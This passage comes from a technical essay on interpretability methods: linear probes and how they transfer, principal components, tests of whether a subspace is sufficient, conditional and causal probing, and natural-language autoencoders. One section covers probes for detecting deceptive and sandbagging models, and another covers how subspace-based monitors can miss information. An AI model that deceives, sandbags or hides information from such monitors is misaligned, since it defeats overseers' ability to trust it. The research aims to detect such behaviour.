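Further training of the model can also make probes work less well on a new dataset. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base Llama-3.1-70B model, but 0.62 in the chat model.

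### Do perpendicular probes mean separate representations?

The angle between two probes' weight vectors, which researchers often use to compare them, can be misleading. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.0001, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Yet they give almost the same scores, because the second coordinate hardly changes.

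Ying and colleagues therefore used a measure that takes the covariance matrix of the test data, Σ, into account:

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

For the two probes in the example, this measure is 0.995. It equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of domains, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%.

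The close fit isn't very surprising, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it should do well too. The measure also can't be used to predict whether a probe will fail on a new kind of lie before labeled examples of that lie are available, because computing it requires a probe trained on them. But it shows that perpendicular weight vectors are weak evidence for separate representations of truth.

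### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published several datasets in 2025 for testing whether linear probes can detect strategic deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on one of these datasets, which contains role-played deception, and tested it on three others.

A probe trained on role-playing data had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Probes trained on the test datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing data. Those components therefore contained the relevant information, but the role-playing probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer reliably.

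Next, Yoo and Skapars looked for a smaller subspace in which a probe trained on role-playing would transfer. A greedy search guided by labeled examples from the test dataset needed only 8 to 15 components. A more practical version used no data from the test sets. They gave a language model the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked whether the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. This method selected 19 components. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder datasets.

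| Test data | All dimensions | 19 components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Here, a small part of the representation worked better than the whole because it kept the probe from using clues specific to the role-playing data. The last column is an upper limit on what choosing components can achieve, since nobody has labels for a kind of deception that hasn't appeared yet. The results come from one small model and one training dataset.

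### When every dataset shares the confound

Transfer to a new dataset is good evidence that a probe detects the intended property only if the new dataset lacks the confound in the training data. *Rift* (2026) reports a lie detector for Qwen2.5-1.5B that was trained on geography and transferred perfectly to science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Testing the probe on lies in a different format would show whether it detects lying or just the template.

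The problem is even harder to escape when the confound and the label are identical. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions of each type, with a separate benchmark for each:

- Deduction: logic problems from LogiQA 2.0
- Induction: science questions from ARC-Challenge
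- Abduction, or finding the best explanation: pairs of observations from αNLI

The researchers took representations from the last token of the prompt, before the model started its answer. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe that identified each question's source benchmark was necessarily also 100% accurate, because the labels were the same.

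In their main follow-up test, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each representation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the original probe had detected only the format of the task.

I don't think this test supports that conclusion. Subtracting whatever the benchmark predicts makes the average representation almost the same for all three benchmarks, and therefore for all three types of reasoning. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can then extract almost no information about the type of reasoning. So the accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the test may remove real information,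 and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the length.

Their other tests are more informative but still weak:

- Using only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options per question, the probe remained nearly perfect. It therefore didn't need the number of options. It could have used vocabulary or subject matter, but also the type of reasoning.
- They compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type. The closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance.
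- They added the difference between the averages for two types to the model's representations while it retried questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, but the test used no more than 15 questions.

These experiments show that the perfect score is no evidence for separate types of reasoning, but they leave open what the probe detected. To find out, researchers would need to put all three types of question in the same format, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend, or use several benchmarks for each type and test the probe on one left out of its training.

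### The largest principal components

Researchers often simplify a representation by keeping only its largest principal components, the directions along which it varies most. These directions depend on the dataset as well as the network, so the simplification can fail on new data, just as a probe can.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. Attention in the second layer found the opening bracket that each closing bracket had to match. The researchers reduced the vectors that control this attention from 32 dimensions to a few, using a method closely related to principal component analysis.

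With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The largest components captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new arrangements.

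The same thing happened in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues reduced one attention head at a time from 64 dimensions to 16. The worst case was a head that helped the model repeat a name from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated names in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it hadn't trained on. They found no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

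### Why variance isn't information

A representation can vary a lot along a direction that holds no information about the properties of interest. For example, let e and q be independent properties, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, let n be normally distributed noise with variance 1, and let the representation be (5n, 3e, q). The principal components are then the three coordinates.

| Coordinate | Variance | Share of variance | Information about e | Information about q |
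|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5n | 25 | 71% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 3e | 9 | 26% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| q | 1 | 3% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two largest components account for 97% of the variance and contain no information about q. Multiplying the last coordinate by 10 would increase its variance enough to make it the largest component, but would add no information, because dividing by 10 recovers the original values. Information depends on how well one can tell a signal's values apart, so a small signal can hold as much as a large one if there is little noise or rounding error.

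Properties that matter equally can explain very different amounts of the variance in a trained network's representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 0s and 1s. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature could be decoded perfectly from the two largest principal components alone, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

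Easy features get more variance partly because networks learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before the easy one, the difference in variance shrank but didn't disappear. A complex feature can also be computed in several ways, which may spread its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data got less variance too. The bias isn't universal. In one experiment, a common type of image network gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although it learned colour sooner.

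This bias affects which property a probe relies on when two are correlated. Suppose that e and q are always equal in the training data and the representation is (3e, q). Changing the score by a given amount takes three times as much weight on q as on 3e, so a probe that favours small weights will rely mostly on e. Its score is proportional to 9e + q, so its prediction matches e whenever the two properties disagree. If the researcher wanted to detect q, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% on data where the two are unrelated.

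Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on their networks' representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were weakly related to the label, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both features became more reliable predictors of the label, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one.

Keeping only the largest components won't necessarily fix a probe that relies on the wrong feature. Yoo and Skapars compared the components their greedy search chose for a deception probe with the same number of the largest components. The largest components did far worse on the two harder datasets.

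## How can one test whether a subspace holds everything about a property?

A subspace can account for most of a representation's variance, or support an accurate probe, and still lack some of the information about a property. To check for this, a researcher can train separate probes of the same kind on the subspace, on its complement, and on both together.

The table shows four possible patterns of results. In each example, the subspace is the first coordinate and the complement is the second. The property y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, s is a random sign unrelated to y, and n and m are independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracies are the best that any probe could reach.

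| Pattern | Representation | Subspace alone | Complement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (y + n, m) | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Copied | (y + n, y + n) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Split | (y + n, y + m) | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Joint | (ys, s) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The subspace is sufficient if adding the complement doesn't improve the prediction. This is true of both the concentrated and copied patterns, but ablating the subspace makes the property undecodable only in the concentrated one. If the network's behaviour stays the same after ablation in the copied pattern, the network may be using the other copy.

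In the split pattern, each part lacks some of the information about the property. A monitor that used only the subspace would make about twice as many errors as one that used both parts. The first two measurements are the same in the split and copied patterns, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

When two parts of a representation hold the information about a property jointly, ablating either part destroys all of it, so a single ablation can't show that one part held it alone.

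Real representations can mix these patterns, and the pattern a test finds depends on the probe. For the film reviews, linear probes for the verdict score 90% on w, 50% on its complement and 90% on both together, so the information appears to be concentrated in w. Probes that can multiply coordinates score 90%, 50% and 100% on the same inputs, so the information about the remaining 10% of reviews is joint.

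If neither of two parts of a representation helps a linear probe predict a property, as measured by cross-entropy, the two together won't help either. This follows from the theorem behind LEACE, which shows that a representation is useless to linear probes exactly when its average is the same in every class. If that is true of both parts, it is true of the whole. But two parts that are each almost useless to a linear probe can still be very informative together, as when one coordinate cancels the noise in another.

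The complement often has thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained on few examples may overfit and miss information that the complement adds. The claim that it adds nothing is more convincing if non-linear probes and probes trained on more data also find no additional information.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the first score from the third gives the amount that the complement adds to the subspace. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed this kind of comparison for a representation h and any baseline b, such as a fixed word embedding. Their measure is

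Perf([b; h]) − Perf([b; 0]).

Here [b; h] is the two vectors joined end to end, 0 is a vector of zeros in place of h, and Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the result estimates the conditional usable information, I_V(h → Y | b).

Researchers had usually trained one probe on h and another on b and subtracted the scores. This can be misleading when h and b hold different information. In the split pattern, each part scores 84%, so the difference is 0, although adding one part to the other raises accuracy by 8 points. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the word embedding would score higher than the representation and the difference would be negative.

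They used linear probes to compare the two layers of ELMo, with ELMo's own word embeddings as the baseline. The results are in bits.

| Property | Simple difference, layer 1 | Simple difference, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 classes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
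| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang did not settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because words are easier to identify from layer 1. Conditional probing gives both probes the word embedding, which removes most of that advantage, and the gap between the layers falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

Even the remaining gap may not mean much, because the estimates can be off by about 0.01 bits. The true conditional value can't be lower than the simple difference, since a probe that receives both vectors can ignore b, but the estimate for sentiment in layer 1 is 0.01 bits lower.

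In the transformer RoBERTa, the simple difference suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of the lost information was already available from the word embedding, and that the information added by context persisted through many more layers.

Hewitt and colleagues' method applies directly to subspaces, though they didn't test it on them. The projection Bh is the baseline, and the complement takes the place of h. For linear probes, this is the same as comparing a probe on Bh with one on the whole representation h, since a linear probe on h can already use any projection of h.

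### Using the model's own predictions

The result of a probing test depends on which probe the researcher chooses. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by using the language model's own next-word predictions. For verbal number, the paper uses pairs of singular and plural verbs, such as "walks" and "walk". The probabilities the model gives to the singular and plural forms show how strongly a representation favours one number over the other.

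They propose four criteria for an ideal concept subspace:

- Erasure: the complement holds no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the subspace holds all the information about the concept.
- Containment: the subspace holds no other information about the next word.
- Stability: the complement keeps all the other information about the next word.

Correlations make the first criterion harder to apply. In their example, a model uses "walk" only in the plural, 30% of the time, and "go" only in the singular, 70% of the time. Even if number has its own direction, the choice of verb reveals the number, so the complement still holds all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would require erasing the choice of verb too.

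Guerner and colleagues therefore remove the correlation by combining each complement with the subspace component of a randomly chosen text. The complement for "walk" then occurs with a singular component 70% of the time, as does the complement for "go", so it no longer helps predict grammatical number.

LEACE was used to find a one-dimensional subspace for number in two models. The table gives the results as percentages of the corresponding information in the full representation.

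| Criterion | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 78% | 76% |
| Encapsulation | 52% | 55% |
| Containment | 87% | 78% |
| Stability | 100% | 105% |

An ideal subspace would score 100% on all four. The 105% is possible because the mixed representations have a different distribution from the original ones. In GPT-2 Large, the direction held 52% of the information about number and the complement held 22%, which leaves about a quarter unaccounted for.

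Some of that quarter may be joint information, which random mixing would destroy. But some may be a side effect of the mixing, which creates representations the model never produces naturally. Guerner and colleagues also can't tell whether the direction fails to capture everything about number because correlations biased LEACE's estimate or because the models encode number non-linearly.

The direction held only about half the information, but it was enough to control the output. When the researchers replaced the component along this direction with one from singular or plural contexts, the models favoured the matching verb form almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct one. So even precise control over a property through a subspace is weak evidence that the subspace holds everything about it.

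The method works only for properties that affect the next word. To study opinions in restaurant reviews, the researchers had to add a prompt such as "The food was" to the end of each review.

### A test of 73 dimensions

Language models can infer a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small subspace holds what Llama-3-8B learns from such examples. The tasks involved 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital.

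They took the representation at the last token of the prompt in layer 30 and found the directions that varied most closely with the output vectors of the correct answers. The representation has 4,096 dimensions, but 73 directions were enough to account for 98% of this shared variation.

In one experiment, researchers ran a model on each question with and without examples and calculated how the examples changed the representation. They then added only the part of this change in the subspace, or only the part in the complement, to the representation in the run without examples.

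| What the model received | Accuracy, 1 example | Accuracy, 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the subspace | 51% | About 66% |
| Change in the complement | 39% | 58% |
| The examples themselves | 55% | 75% |

With 12 examples, the subspace was about 9 points less accurate than the full model, so it wasn't sufficient. The complement also held some of the information. If accuracy without examples was about 40%, as in the paper's main experiment, the examples raised it by 35 points in the full model, about 26 with the subspace alone and about 18 with the complement alone. The last two gains add up to more than 35, which suggests that some of the information was available from either part.

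In the main experiment, however, patching the subspace raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, close to the 66.0% the model reached with normal examples, while patching the complement had no effect. Tang and colleagues emphasise this result but acknowledge that the complement is informative, and they describe the subspace as the dominant but not the only carrier of the information.

In a third experiment, some of the information seems to depend on the subspace and its complement together. The model had to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. The researchers patched representations from French prompts into Spanish ones and counted how often the model gave the French word. It did so 52.6% of the time when they patched the whole representation, 29.6% when they patched only a 92-dimensional subspace, and 0.7% when they patched only the complement. Patching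 both parts together therefore had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

This doesn't prove that the information is joint, because an answer counts as correct only if its token has the highest score. If each part raises the French word's score a little, the two together may make it the highest even if neither does alone.

It is also unclear whether the patches transferred the rule for finding the answer or only the answer itself, since the clean and corrupted prompts asked the same question. The researchers also chose the directions for their relation to the answers, and layer 30 is close to the output of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Patching from a prompt with the same rule but a different question would help show which one the patches transferred.

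### A test of one direction

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a single direction with a probe on all 1,024 dimensions of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The task was to separate 200 math problems, labeled as reasoning, from 200 trivia questions, labeled as factual recall. The direction was the difference between the two class averages. At their best layers, both methods were 99.75% accurate, each making one mistake in 400.

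A yes-or-no linear probe always bases its prediction on one number, w·h. If the evidence were spread over many directions, training would combine it into a single w, and that direction would match the full probe by definition. This undercuts Nabi's argument that the full probe should have done better by combining directions if several carried the distinction. Nabi also tested the probe's own direction, which was guaranteed to match.

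The difference between averages can do much worse than the best linear probe when one coordinate cancels the noise in another, so the match wasn't guaranteed. The result shows that a simple method of finding a direction works well on this task, but not how many directions hold the information.

Since the direction made only one mistake, the full probe had almost no room to do better. The direction is therefore nearly sufficient for predicting these 400 labels, whatever kind of probe is used. But a classifier that used only word frequencies was 96% accurate, so the direction may separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia and have little to do with reasoning or recall. A harder set of examples, on which the full probe made more mistakes, would better test whether the other dimensions add anything.

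The comparison also requires a probe on the complement to distinguish the concentrated pattern from the copied one. In the middle layers, the probe's direction and the difference between class averages had a cosine similarity as low as 0.73. Both still separated the classes almost perfectly, so the model has no unique direction for this distinction.

Nabi then examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning on math problems. A newly trained probe was still 99.5% accurate, but the new difference between averages had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the old one. Evidence that a direction is sufficient may therefore no longer hold after further training.

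### Reconstructing the whole representation

To show that a description captures a whole representation, a researcher can't test every possible property. An alternative is to reconstruct the representation from the description and measure the error. A common score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average representation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

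Sparse autoencoders are trained partly to minimise this error. They represent h as a list of active latents and their strengths, and the remainder, h − ĥ, is what that list leaves out. The three measurements also work with ĥ in place of the subspace and h − ĥ in place of the complement.

An autoencoder can have a high FVE and still omit important information. Suppose an autoencoder for the film reviews reconstructs the first two coordinates perfectly but has no latent for sarcasm, so it always outputs the average value of the third coordinate. The first two coordinates have a total variance of 50 and the third has a variance of 2.25, so the FVE is 50/52.25, or 96%. But the reconstruction doesn't distinguish sincere from sarcastic reviews, so no probe on it can get more than 90% of the verdicts right.

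Another description might keep only the projection on w and the third coordinate. Its FVE is 52% because it omits the language, but it still determines every verdict.

### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies reconstruction to descriptions in ordinary language. The system uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word embedding and generates a short text describing it. The second estimates the vector from this text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions.

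The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models, so the descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The score doesn't reflect the length of the original vector, because the researchers scale every activation to length 1.

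A good reconstruction wouldn't help a human reader if the text worked as a private code between the two copies. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The texts still often made false claims about the input. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training even as the FVE rose. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions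 of neighbouring tokens.

The FVE also doesn't reliably rank descriptions of different models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than two smaller models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the models and the amount of training differed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions reflect information that the model uses. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words, and reconstructed a vector from each version of the description. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

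The descriptions contain errors, so the researchers use them to form hypotheses, which they then check with other methods. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a non-native speaker. The researchers later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.
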